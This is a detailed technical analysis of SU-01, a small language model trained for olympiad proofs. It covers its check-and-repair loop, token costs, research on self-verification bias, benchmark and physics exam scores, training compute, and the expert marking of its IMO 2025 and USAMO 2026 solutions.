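The verifier must report faults but not fix them, and it sorts them into two kinds. A critical error is a false statement or an invalid inference. The verifier skips any steps that depend on the error but still checks the independent parts of the proof. A justification gap is a step that may well be true but lacks a proper argument. The verifier assumes the step is true and continues, so a single report can cover several gaps.

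The assumed edge line in the sunny-line problem is a justification gap. A good report would confirm that the rest of the argument works if the assumption holds, so the solver could keep the rest.

The self-improvement step gives the model a second response, with more reasoning tokens, to continue working on its solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per response, and Huang and Yang found that it almost always used all of them on the first draft.

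### Results with commercial models

Huang and Yang compare their loop with tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates language models on recent mathematics contests. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and pick the most promising one, which people then marked.

| Model | Best of 32 solutions | Full loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
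| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

The best-of-32 scores equal about 13, 9 and 16 points out of 42, all below the bronze medal cutoff of 19. Huang and Yang give no score for single responses on the IMO, but they read a random sample of first drafts and judged the quality "pretty low". None of the three models solved Problem 6, even with the full loop.

The loop probably did better mainly because it can fill a gap in a promising proof, whereas picking the best of 32 solutions doesn't help if all 32 have gaps. However, the comparison doesn't control for computation, and the loop may have used many more than 32 responses on the harder problems. The marking also differs, since Huang and Yang print the proofs as evidence but cite no outside marks for them.

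In the first experiments, Gemini also received hints to try induction on Problem 1 and coordinate geometry on Problem 2. It later solved both problems without the hints, but used more computation.

The 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students was a cleaner test, as it took place after Huang and Yang had released their code. MathArena ran the loop itself, again with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model scored 57.7% on its own, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 contestants. With the loop it scored 94.5%, enough for third place.

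### The loop in SU-01

Li and colleagues took over this procedure for SU-01, which plays both roles:

1. Draft: SU-01 writes a complete solution.
2. Self-improvement: it goes back over the draft, repairs weak steps and tries to complete the argument.
3. Bug report: it checks the whole proof and lists errors, unjustified claims and missing cases.
4. Verdict: in a short response, it reads the report and decides whether the proof passes.
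5. Repair: if the proof fails, SU-01 rewrites it using the report and returns to step 3. If the proof passes, it goes back to step 3 unchanged for another check.

A run ends in success when the proof passes five checks in a row, and in failure when it fails ten in a row. It also ends after 30 rounds of checking and repair. Each problem gets at most ten runs, each starting from a new draft.

A failure resets the count of passes to zero, and a pass resets the count of failures. If a proof passes four checks and fails the fifth, SU-01 rewrites it, and the new version needs five passes of its own. This makes sense because a repair can introduce a new mistake.

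The ten runs are useful only if they differ. Li and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, to 1.0. Huang and Yang had used 0.1 for Gemini and Grok, a setting that keeps a model close to its most likely response. SU-01's drafts should therefore vary more from run to run.

SU-01's search is narrower than those of the earlier open models. Its ten runs of 30 rounds allow at most 300 checks per problem, while Nemotron-Cascade 2 made 8,192 in its first round. Nemotron kept many proofs and repeatedly selected the best ones. Each SU-01 run works on a single proof, so a bad idea in the draft can persist for the whole run unless a repair replaces it.

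### Token use

Li and colleagues measured how long SU-01's responses were on USAMO 2026:

| Response | Median length (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Draft | 106,000 |
| Repair | 83,000 |
| Bug report | 28,700 |
| Verdict | 404 |

These medians give a rough idea of the cost of a problem. The quickest possible success needs a draft, one round of self-improvement and five checks that all pass. If self-improvement takes as long as a repair, the total is

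106,000 + 83,000 + 5 × (28,700 + 404) ≈ 335,000 tokens

At the other extreme, SU-01 could use all ten runs, with 30 rounds in each and a repair in every round:

10 × [106,000 + 83,000 + 30 × (28,700 + 404 + 83,000)] ≈ 35 million tokens

The ceiling is about a hundred times the cost of a quick success. (By the stopping rules it should be slightly lower, because a run can only last 30 rounds if at least two checks pass, and a proof that passes needs no repair.)

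Both totals are rough sums of medians. Some repairs were far longer than the median, and the figures combine easy and hard problems, so a hard problem could well take more tokens per response. A single response could be up to 160,000 tokens long.

Li and colleagues don't report how many runs each problem took, so a six-problem exam could have used between a few million and about 200 million tokens. According to the model card, *SU-01*, the code for the loop is public, so other groups can measure this.

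### Tokens and exam hours

An IMO contestant has 4.5 hours for three problems, an average of 90 minutes each. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, a quick success would take SU-01 about 56 minutes. Generating the full 35 million tokens would take more than four days if the ten runs followed one another, or about ten hours if they all ran at once.

The speed of 100 tokens per second is only an example, and faster hardware would shorten all these times without making SU-01 better at mathematics. A contestant also can't work on ten independent attempts at once and has to decide when to leave one problem for another, while SU-01 gets a separate budget for each problem.

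Word counts, like hours, are a poor way to compare SU-01's effort with a human contestant's. SU-01 has to write out nearly all its working as text, but a contestant can test and reject an idea without writing anything down. Nobody has a reliable rate for converting that unwritten thought into tokens.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

Someone solving a problem has to find an idea that works, often after trying many that don't, while someone checking a proof already has the idea and needs only to test each step. In the sunny-line proof for n = 4, for example, thinking of counting points may take a long time, but confirming that four lines with at most two points each can't cover ten points takes only a moment.

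*Hard2Verify* (2025) compared how well models write and judge proof steps, using 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking every step. When the three models judged their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was nearly always higher than the share they had written correctly.

This is a fairly low bar, though. A checker that approves every step is right about all the correct steps and wrong about the rest, so it would tie without finding any errors. Many weaker models in the study approved nearly every step.

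Missing arguments are especially hard to notice because the checker has to identify something the proof leaves out. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then applied it to all inputs. Another solution covered only some of the cases. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted both arguments.

Longer checks helped gpt-oss-120b, the model that judged final answers in SU-01's coarse RL. It scored 61.5 out of 100 for judging steps at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. SU-01's bug reports have a median length of 28,700 tokens, which at least leaves room for similarly careful checking.

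### Models that overlook their own mistakes

SU-01 uses the same parameters to write proofs and to check them. If it gives a high probability to a false step when writing a proof, it will probably favour that step again when checking the proof.

*Hard2Verify* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may simply have been harder to spot.

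*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these explanations, though for questions about medical images, not proofs. Six models judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written each one. The analysis controlled for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Every model was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than the others', with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high.

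Suppose a model accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds by 2.32 raises the acceptance rate to 37%, and multiplying them by 8.53 raises it to 68%. The judges worked in a fresh context, without the text that led to the answer, so giving SU-01 only the finished proof to check is unlikely to remove the problem.

The broadest evidence comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the benefit of a checker as

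gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct)

If 40% of a model's answers are right, and 60% of those that pass the check are right, the gain from checking is 20 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Stronger solvers were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers.

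Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from an extra check because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of responses from Qwen3 models, the family SU-01 descends from, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

There is good reason to expect checking to help SU-01 more than it helped the models in the study. Mathematics and logic were among the areas where checking helped most. The study also graded only final answers, limited each response to 8,192 tokens and used the checks to filter answers, not to repair them. A bug report on a long proof can be useful even if the model would have accepted the proof's final answer. Still, the results suggest that a checker from another model family might have caught errors that SU-01 missed. Huang and Yang propose combining several models for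 this reason.

### What five passes can catch

Repeated checks help if the model sometimes notices an error and sometimes misses it. *Hard2Verify* provides figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a close relative of the model from which P1 was built. It rejected only 59.5% of flawed solutions, so about 40.5% passed, while GPT-5 rejected 93.7%. If every check were independent, the chance of a given flawed proof passing five in a row would be

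0.405⁵ ≈ 0.011

or about 1%. But if the model made the same judgement every time, all the flawed proofs that passed the first check would pass the other four as well, and the rate would stay at 40.5%. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

The loop is very sensitive to how well the model checks proofs, because even with independent checks, a weak checker has many chances to accept a wrong one. Suppose that SU-01 can't solve a problem, so every draft and repair is flawed, and that the search ends with the first accepted proof. If each flawed proof has a 40.5% chance of passing a check, a run of up to 30 rounds has about a 16% chance of producing five passes in a row. Over ten runs, the chance of accepting a wrong proof is roughly 80%. If the chance of passing each check were 10%, it would be only about 0.2%.

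The five-pass rule can also reject correct proofs. Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted 88.1% of correct solutions, and at that rate only about 53% of correct proofs would pass five independent checks in a row. The rest would go to repair, where SU-01 might improve the wording or damage a valid argument.

*Hard2Verify* also found that a majority vote over as many as 16 short checks was hardly better than one check. This matters less for SU-01, because under its five-pass rule one objection is enough. If each check has a 30% chance of detecting a particular error, most checks will miss it, and so will a majority vote. But five independent checks have an 83% chance of detecting it at least once.

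Neither Huang and Yang nor Li and colleagues give an error rate for their checker. Huang and Yang say from experience that theirs seldom missed critical errors but sometimes flagged gaps that a mathematician would consider trivial. The experts' marks don't show how often SU-01 accepted a wrong proof, because they cover only one final solution per problem, and a wrong solution could come from the checker accepting it by mistake or from the search reaching its limit.

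### Training for the loop

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much more accurate at checking their own work when trained directly to do it, and could judge other models' solutions too. A version of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained this way also gained much more from repeated checking than one trained only to solve problems.

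DeepSeekMath-V2 is a stronger example because it works on olympiad proofs. Shao and colleagues let it revise its solutions to problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, and the average quality rose substantially as they allowed more attempts, up to eight. The proofs it rated highest were also much better than average. On contest problems it failed to solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

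SU-01 learned to write bug reports by imitating its teacher model during fine-tuning, and it was trained to repair proofs during refined RL. The reward for a repair depended on the new proof, not on whether the criticism was accurate, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2 was rewarded partly for judging its own proof correctly. SU-01 may therefore be better at repairing proofs than at deciding when one is finished.

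Li and colleagues also don't report how P1, the starting model, performs in the loop that took SU-01 from bronze to gold on IMO 2025. So it isn't clear how much the training improved SU-01's ability to use the loop.

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that P1 would have struggled. Liu, Zheng and colleagues report that small open models often check their work poorly and follow instructions unreliably, so Huang and Yang's loop may accept a wrong solution or give up after ten failures. In their experience, giving up too early was the more serious limitation.

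Their alternative drops both stopping rules and keeps revising. Let a be the chance that a round turns a wrong solution into a correct one, and b the chance that it does the reverse. If these chances stay constant, the share of correct solutions eventually approaches

a ÷ (a + b)

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.02, this is about 71%, although the model fixes only one wrong solution in twenty per round. Liu and colleagues ran many such chains in parallel with an 8-billion-parameter model and took a majority vote on the final answers. The model solved five of nine AIME problems it had failed before, one of them after 80 rounds and about 10 million tokens.

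A small model can benefit from repeated revision without special training for it, at least when the task is to find an answer. Proofs are harder because two correct proofs can look very different, so a simple majority vote doesn't work. Revising proofs still requires a reliable way to recognise a correct one, and P1's training had rewarded only final answers.

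## Benchmark scores, physics exams and training cost

SU-01's clearest advantage over other models of its size is in writing proofs. On final answers it matches the general model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and two general models of similar size also passed both IPhO gold lines. There is little evidence that its skills carried over to chemistry and biology. Its training used little data and fairly little hardware, but the published figures leave out the cost of the larger models it depended on.

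### Scores after each stage

Li and colleagues tested the model after each stage on AnswerBench, for final answers, and on both halves of ProofBench, for whole proofs.

| Stage | AnswerBench | ProofBench Basic | ProofBench Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, the starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| After coarse RL | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| After refined RL (SU-01) | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |
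| SU-01 with test-time scaling | – | 91.0% | 49.5% |

(Their main results list P1 at 69.3% on AnswerBench, presumably a rounding difference.)

Both benchmarks come from Google DeepMind. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems from past olympiads, 100 each in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The researchers altered the problems, for example by changing numbers or adding irrelevant details, so that a memorised answer would not help. Every model they tried did worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

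ProofBench is much smaller, with 30 problems in each half. The Basic half consists mainly of reworded existing problems, up to medium IMO difficulty. The Advanced half is structured as five complete IMO papers. IMO medallists wrote 18 of its problems from scratch, six are altered problems from IMO 2024, and six come unchanged from USAMO 2025.

Each problem is worth 7 points, so each half is worth 210. The percentages in the table all match whole numbers of points (38.1% is 80 out of 210), so the team probably graded just one response per problem, whereas it averaged the AnswerBench scores over four runs.

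The score from a single run of 30 problems can vary a lot by chance. If a model had an even chance of solving each of ten Advanced problems and its results on the rest never changed, two runs would typically differ by about two complete proofs. Refined RL added 27 points on the Advanced half, equivalent to nearly four complete proofs, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

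### The automatic grader

Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the proofs, giving each 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Luong and colleagues' grading method provides it with the problem, the proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines. They compared its average marks for 14 public models with those of human experts. The correlation was 0.96 on the Basic half and 0.93 on the Advanced half, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For 170 internal Google systems, it was 0.87.

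These figures are good evidence that the grader ranks models in roughly the right order. They are weaker evidence of whether a score is too high or too low, because a grader that added ten points to every model's score would still have a perfect correlation. The grader also makes mistakes on individual proofs, sometimes missing a large logical error or penalising a correct solution for being unusual. Luong and colleagues used human marks for their own main results and recommend that people check the automatic ones.

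By score alone, SU-01's 38.1% would have placed second on the human-marked Advanced leaderboard that Luong and colleagues published in late 2025, just ahead of a lighter version of Gemini Deep Think (37.6%) and far behind the gold-medal version (65.7%). But a different grader marked SU-01's answers, and the problems had been public for about six months when SU-01 came out.

Public problems tend to end up in training data. Luong and colleagues suspected that this had affected Grok 4 Heavy, which scored 76.2% on the USAMO 2025 problems but only 11.1% on the new ones. The SU-01 team filtered its training data for test problems, but some overlap could remain. The team doesn't report separate scores for the old and new Advanced problems, which would be a simple way to check.

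### Why fine-tuning lowered the answer score

Fine-tuning lowered P1's AnswerBench score by about nine points, but it raised the Basic proof score by 24 points and more than doubled the Advanced proof score. Li and colleagues attribute this to a shift from finding short answers towards longer proof search and self-checking.

This fits P1's earlier training, which rewarded answers regardless of the working. P1 probably lost many ProofBench points on problems it could solve, because it did not write out a complete argument. Fine-tuning could recover those points without making P1 better at solving problems. AnswerBench gives no credit for a better argument, so it shows only the damage to P1's existing skills.

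The shortness of the examples may have added to that damage. None was longer than 8,192 tokens, while P1 had been trained with responses of up to 64,000. A model that learns to finish early will do worse on problems that need a long search. This is only a guess, because the team doesn't report response lengths after fine-tuning.

Most of the damage seems to have been easy to undo. Coarse RL raised the AnswerBench score from 59.8% to 77.2% in 96 steps, during which the model saw each problem 1.4 times on average. That is very little practice for learning new olympiad mathematics, so the fine-tuned model probably still had most of P1's skill and needed to learn to use it in the new style.

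Coarse RL also improved proof scores by a surprising amount, given that proofs did not count toward its reward. It added 40 points on the Basic half and 22 on the Advanced half, compared with 50 and 18 for fine-tuning.

### Why refined RL mainly helped with hard problems

Refined RL, which rewarded complete proofs, added one point on the Basic half and 27 on the Advanced half. The Basic half still had room for improvement, since test-time scaling later added 29 points there.

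The choice of training problems is a better explanation. This stage skipped problems the model always solved, and its repair prompts and replay favoured problems it usually failed. Most of the useful practice was therefore on hard problems, of which the Basic half has few.

The reward probably also mattered more on hard problems, where a correct answer is more likely to involve a guess or a gap in the reasoning that coarse RL could not detect.

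SU-01's AnswerBench score rose by only 0.3 points during refined RL, so training on proofs neither harmed nor much improved its ability to find answers.

Luong and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's loop, which SU-01 uses for test-time scaling. Under human grading, the loop raised Gemini's Basic score from 55.2% to 69.5% and its Advanced score from 17.6% to 24.8%. SU-01 gained about as much on the Basic half (14 points) and more on the Advanced half (11 points against 7). The two models had different graders, but it looks as if a small model trained in checking and repair can use the loop at least as well as a commercial model without special training for it.

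### Proof scores against other models

Li and colleagues ran the other models themselves, with the same automatic grader. All of these scores except one are for direct generation.

| Model | Basic | Advanced | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 96.7% | 64.8% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.2% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| SU-01 with test-time scaling | 91.0% | 49.5% | 70.2% |
| SU-01 | 77.1% | 38.1% | 57.6% |
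| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (teacher) | 77.6% | 34.3% | 56.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 77.1% | 28.6% | 52.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 51.0% | 16.7% | 33.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.7% | 16.2% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 39.1% | 7.1% | 23.1% |
| P1 | 33.8% | 6.2% | 20.0% |

SU-01 scores far above the general models of its size, but it leads Nemotron-Cascade 2 by only 20 points out of 420, or about three complete proofs. These two are the only small models in the table that were trained on Speciale's proofs, and none of the others scored above 34%. Those proofs may therefore explain much of their lead over the rest.

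With test-time scaling, SU-01 came within 2.4 percentage points of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison favors SU-01, which could check and rewrite its proofs many times, while Gemini wrote one response. Gemini's API also limited that response to 65,535 tokens, while SU-01's limit was at least 160,000. Without test-time scaling for SU-01, Gemini leads by 15 points, and it would presumably also improve if it could check and rewrite its proofs.

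SU-01 does not lead models of its size on final-answer tests. Li and colleagues average scores from five tests: AnswerBench, AMO-Bench, the 2025 and 2026 AIME, and a set of science questions. SU-01 averaged 77.3%, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 77.4%, and the other small models averaged between 69% and 72%.

SU-01 did best among the small models on AMO-Bench (59.8% against Qwen's 58.8%) and on both AIME exams (94.6% and 93.3%), while Nemotron-Cascade 2 did best on AnswerBench with 80.5%. Most of these leads are too small to mean much, since two careful teams can evidently differ by one or two points when testing the same model. Yang and colleagues measured Nemotron-Cascade 2 at 79.3% on AnswerBench and 92.4% on the 2025 AIME, while Li and colleagues got 80.5% and 94.2%. SU-01's improvement over P1 on AMO-Bench, from 41.3% to 59.8%, is much larger than these differences.

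### Two scores for the teacher

The table lists Speciale's score as 56.0%, the figure in the paper and the model card, *SU-01*. On the project page, Li and colleagues list it as 45.7%, with 62.9% on the Basic half and 28.6% on the Advanced half. *SU-01 Pipeline*, a second copy of that page, has the same figures. Neither page explains the difference.

The choice of teacher score affects how impressive SU-01 looks. If the teacher scored 56.0%, SU-01 beat it by 7 points out of 420, the value of one proof. If the teacher scored 45.7%, SU-01 beat it by 50 points, the value of about seven proofs.

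The two scores look like the results of two complete tests or two rounds of marking, and a misprint is unlikely. The higher figures correspond to 163 and 72 points on the two halves, the lower ones correspond to 132 and 60, and each pair gives the correct overall percentage.

The sources also disagree about Gemma-4-31B's score on a set of biology questions. The project page and the model card both give 27.5%, but the paper gives 17.5%, and only the paper's figure is consistent with Gemma's overall science score. This suggests that the project page has old figures for both Gemma and Speciale, while the model card has only the old Gemma figure and the paper has neither. The simplest explanation for the Speciale mismatch is that the team tested Speciale again and never updated the page.

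The first test may have gone wrong because Speciale's responses are very long, and a response that runs out of space before the final proof would lose most of its points. The team says it ran Speciale with different software from most of the other models, but doesn't say why. Whatever the cause, 56.0% is the better figure to use, and by that figure SU-01 and its teacher were about equal at writing a proof in one response.

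### Physics exams

The IPhO scores are averages over eight runs, out of 30 points for theory.

| Model | IPhO 2024 | IPhO 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold line | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 25.8 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 25.1 | 21.9 |
| SU-01 with test-time scaling | 25.3 | 21.7 |
| SU-01 | 23.5 | 20.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.4 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24.3 | 19.9 |
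| GLM-4.7-Flash | 22.2 | 19.5 |
| P1 | 23.1 | 17.7 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 21.2 | 16.7 |

A language model, not a physics examiner, graded the exam solutions, using instructions written for physics and a competition-style marking scheme. Li and colleagues took this grading method from Chen and colleagues, who had used it for P1. Li and colleagues don't name the model that did the grading.

SU-01 passed the gold line on both the 2024 and 2025 physics exams, but so did two general models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and both beat SU-01's direct score (without test-time scaling) in 2024. GLM-4.7-Flash missed the 2025 line by only 0.2 points. Li and colleagues call SU-01 the strongest model of its size in both years, but that ranking depends on test-time scaling, and they report no such results for other models on these exams.

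SU-01's training also raised scores less in physics than in mathematics. P1 had already passed the 2024 line, and training raised its score on that year's paper by only 0.4 points. The 2.6-point rise on the 2025 paper was more useful because it put the model above that year's line.

The exams were public before any of these models came out, so some of the models may have been trained on the problems. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports full marks on the 2025 theory problems in five runs of an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but advises caution because Google released the model after the contest. P1's olympiad problems stopped at 2023, which lowers the risk for SU-01. But SU-01's teacher, Speciale, dates from December 2025, five months after the exam.

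### Chemistry and biology

Li and colleagues say that SU-01's skills transferred to sciences outside its training. They tested this with *FrontierScience*, a benchmark built at OpenAI (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Former olympiad medallists and team coaches wrote its 100 Olympiad questions, which have short answers. Scientists wrote its 60 Research questions, each meant to take a specialist at least three to five hours. The questions are original, so memorisation is less of a concern than with the IPhO.

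| Olympiad questions | P1 | SU-01 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 57.5% | 62.5% | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| Chemistry | 57.5% | 69.4% | 74.4% | 61.9% |
| Biology | 27.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Overall | 54.5% | 61.5% | 65.0% | 61.0% |

The overall scores are consistent with a split of 50 physics, 40 chemistry and 10 biology questions. With four runs per question, that split would give 160 chemistry attempts, of which P1 got 92 right and SU-01 got 111, and 40 biology attempts, of which P1 got 11 right and SU-01 got 10. The chemistry gain is large enough to take seriously. The biology scores differ by only one attempt, so they show no evidence of either harm or transfer.

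Even in chemistry, SU-01's performance may not reflect transfer from mathematics and physics. The reinforcement learning used only those two subjects, but the fine-tuning examples also included general science questions. The team acknowledges NaturalReasoning, a collection of 2.8 million questions, as one of its data sources. SU-01 could have learned some chemistry from Speciale's responses. A FrontierScience score from just after fine-tuning would help to separate the two explanations, but the team reports none.

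The Research questions are much harder. GPT-5 marks each response using that question's 10-point marking scheme, and a response needs at least 7 points to pass. Each subject has 20 questions, so each question is worth 5 percentage points of the subject's score.

| Research questions passed | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 |
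| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| SU-01 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| P1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues report these results as percentages that all convert to whole numbers of questions, so these too probably come from one run. SU-01 has the best score among models of its size, 11.7% against 10.0% for Nemotron-Cascade 2, but it leads by only one question, and a single response moving from 6 points to 7 could account for that.

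Wang and colleagues warn that marking with a scheme is less objective than checking a number, and they averaged their own Research scores over 30 runs. Even so, some of their results were odd. GPT-5 tied with the newer GPT-5.2 and beat GPT-5.1, and the older model o3 did slightly worse at high reasoning effort than at medium. One run of 60 questions isn't enough to rank models that differ by one or two passes.

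The comparison with P1 is a little stronger, since SU-01 passed seven questions and P1 passed two. None of the five extra passes was in chemistry, where SU-01 improved most on the Olympiad questions, and three were in biology, where it had not improved on them. If the recipe had taught a general scientific skill, one would expect the gains in each subject to be more similar across the two parts of the benchmark.

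### What the training used

The team fine-tuned SU-01 on 8 GPUs and ran the reinforcement learning on 64. During refined RL, the judge model, DeepSeekMath-V2, used another 32. The team does not report running times or the total cost.

A rough estimate is possible for fine-tuning. Four passes through 338,000 examples of at most 8,192 tokens make no more than about 11 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as generating text:

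6 × 3 billion × 11 billion ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ operations

If each GPU performed 200 trillion useful operations per second, eight of them would finish the fine-tuning in about a day and a half. This estimate simplifies real training, but the fine-tuning clearly took little compute.

Reinforcement learning probably cost more than fine-tuning. Over 200 steps, the model trained on about 205,000 responses, not counting those the system discarded. If they averaged 50,000 tokens, that would be about 10 billion tokens, nearly as many as in fine-tuning, and the model had to generate them before it could learn from them.

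Li and colleagues compare their recipe with the one for Nemotron-Cascade 2.

| | SU-01 | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | P1, already a reasoning model | A base model |
| Fine-tuning examples | 338,000 | About 26.6 million |
| Fine-tuning tokens, at most | About 11 billion | About 540 billion |
| Later training stages | 2 | 7 |
| Responses in those stages | About 205,000 | At least 780,000 |

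NVIDIA used almost 80 times as many fine-tuning examples as SU-01 and roughly 50 times as many tokens, but its examples served a wider purpose. Based on Yang and colleagues' counts, about 5.2 million were mathematics, and only 816,000 concerned proofs. More than 10 million were general chat, and others taught coding, tool use and software engineering. SU-01 needed less data partly because its aim was narrower.

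The difference is smaller in reinforcement learning, where SU-01 may not have used less compute. NVIDIA's later stages used about four times as many responses as SU-01, not counting the last stage, for which the number of steps is missing. But most of those responses were limited to 49,000 tokens, while SU-01's could run to 160,000.

### What the cost figures leave out

Speciale, with 37 billion active parameters, had to write all of SU-01's fine-tuning examples. At two operations per active parameter, each token cost about 74 billion operations to write. Training SU-01 on the same token in all four passes cost about 72 billion:

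4 × 6 × 3 billion = 72 billion

Generating the training examples therefore took about as much computation as fine-tuning on them, not counting the responses the team discarded. Speciale's responses to olympiad problems often run far past the length limit, so the discarded text may well have been longer than the text the team kept. The figure of 8 GPUs for fine-tuning doesn't include any of the computation used to generate responses.

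The larger omission is the training of the other models. P1 had its own long run of reinforcement learning, in addition to Alibaba's training of the underlying Qwen model. Li and colleagues contrast their compact recipe with DeepSeek-V3.2's further pretraining on more than 940 billion tokens, but SU-01 benefited from that training too, because Speciale is a variant of DeepSeek-V3.2. SU-01 also benefited from the mathematicians' marking that went into its judge, DeepSeekMath-V2.

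All these models have open weights, so another group can use the recipe cheaply, without paying to train them again. The recipe shows that a small, already capable model can learn to write much better proofs for a modest additional cost when a strong teacher and judge are available, but not how much a model like SU-01 would cost to develop without them.

The recipe is simple mainly in that it has few stages. Refined RL alone needs a 671-billion-parameter judge and extra components for filtering, repair and replay. Li and colleagues say that SU-01 matched Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on final answers at a substantially lower training cost, but they give no cost for either model. The claim is plausible because Alibaba built Qwen for a much wider range of tasks.

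## The IMO 2025 and USAMO 2026 solutions and their marking

With test-time scaling, SU-01 got full marks on ten of the twelve problems in the two exams and zero on the other two. Three olympiad gold medallists marked these solutions for the team, and neither contest's organisers took part. The 35 points on the USAMO are stronger evidence than the 35 on the IMO, because the USAMO problems appeared after the release of the models that SU-01 learned from, and the score was ten points above the gold line, so it could still earn gold despite a few marking errors.

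### Scores by problem

| Exam | Method | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Direct generation | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| IMO 2025 | Test-time scaling | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 35 |
| USAMO 2026 | Direct generation | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| USAMO 2026 | Test-time scaling | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 35 |

Test-time scaling, a loop of checking and repair, added 14 points on the IMO and 20 on the USAMO. Of those 34 points, 32 came from five problems on which the direct response had earned 0 or 1. The other two came from finishing nearly complete proofs on IMO Problems 4 and 5.

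The direct scores seem to come from a single response per problem, so another attempt could easily have scored a few points more or less.

### Three medallists and an automatic grader

Li and colleagues had three gold medallists mark each test-time solution independently. Each medallist gave 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and the lowest of the three marks counted. All three gave 7 on each of the ten solved problems, and at least one gave 0 on each of the two failures.

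The lowest-mark rule is strict when the experts disagree, but it can't catch a fault that all three overlook or forgive.

An automatic grader marked the direct responses, using reference solutions and marking guidelines prepared by gold medallists from contests such as the IMO or the Chinese olympiad. The team reports no human marks for these responses and no automatic marks for the test-time ones, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the change of marker.

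Still, the change probably explains little of the gain. For it to explain much, the automatic grader would have had to give several complete proofs a 0 or 1, but language models tend to grade too generously, as in Ospanov and colleagues' test. If SU-01's grader did too, the true gain was larger than the reported one.

In official IMO marking, by contrast, all the coordinators for a problem first try it themselves, according to vEnhance, who has worked as one. They then discuss the possible solutions and write a marking scheme before seeing any student papers. vEnhance's team spent nearly a whole day on the first draft. The same scheme applies to every contestant, so a 7 means the same for all of them. Li and colleagues don't say that their experts marked any human papers alongside SU-01's, so it's hard to know whether a 7 from them is equivalent to an official 7.

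### A faulty step that got full marks

The team printed eleven of the twelve test-time solutions in full and part of the twelfth, so anyone can check the marks. At least one solution that received full marks contains a step that fails as written.

In USAMO Problem 5, points D, E and F lie on sides BC, CA and AB of triangle ABC, and the angles AFE, BDF and CED are equal. SU-01 correctly shows that triangle DEF has the same angles as ABC, with the angles at E, F and D equal to those at A, B and C respectively.

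Two triangles with the same angles have the same shape, but one may be a mirror image of the other. SU-01's algebra works only if they are not mirror images. To rule out that case, its solution reflects the whole figure if necessary, but this flips both triangles, so they would still be mirror images of each other.

Adding one sentence fixes the proof. D, E and F lie on the sides BC, CA and AB, so going from E to F to D goes around the figure in the same direction as going from A to B to C, and the triangles can't be mirror images.

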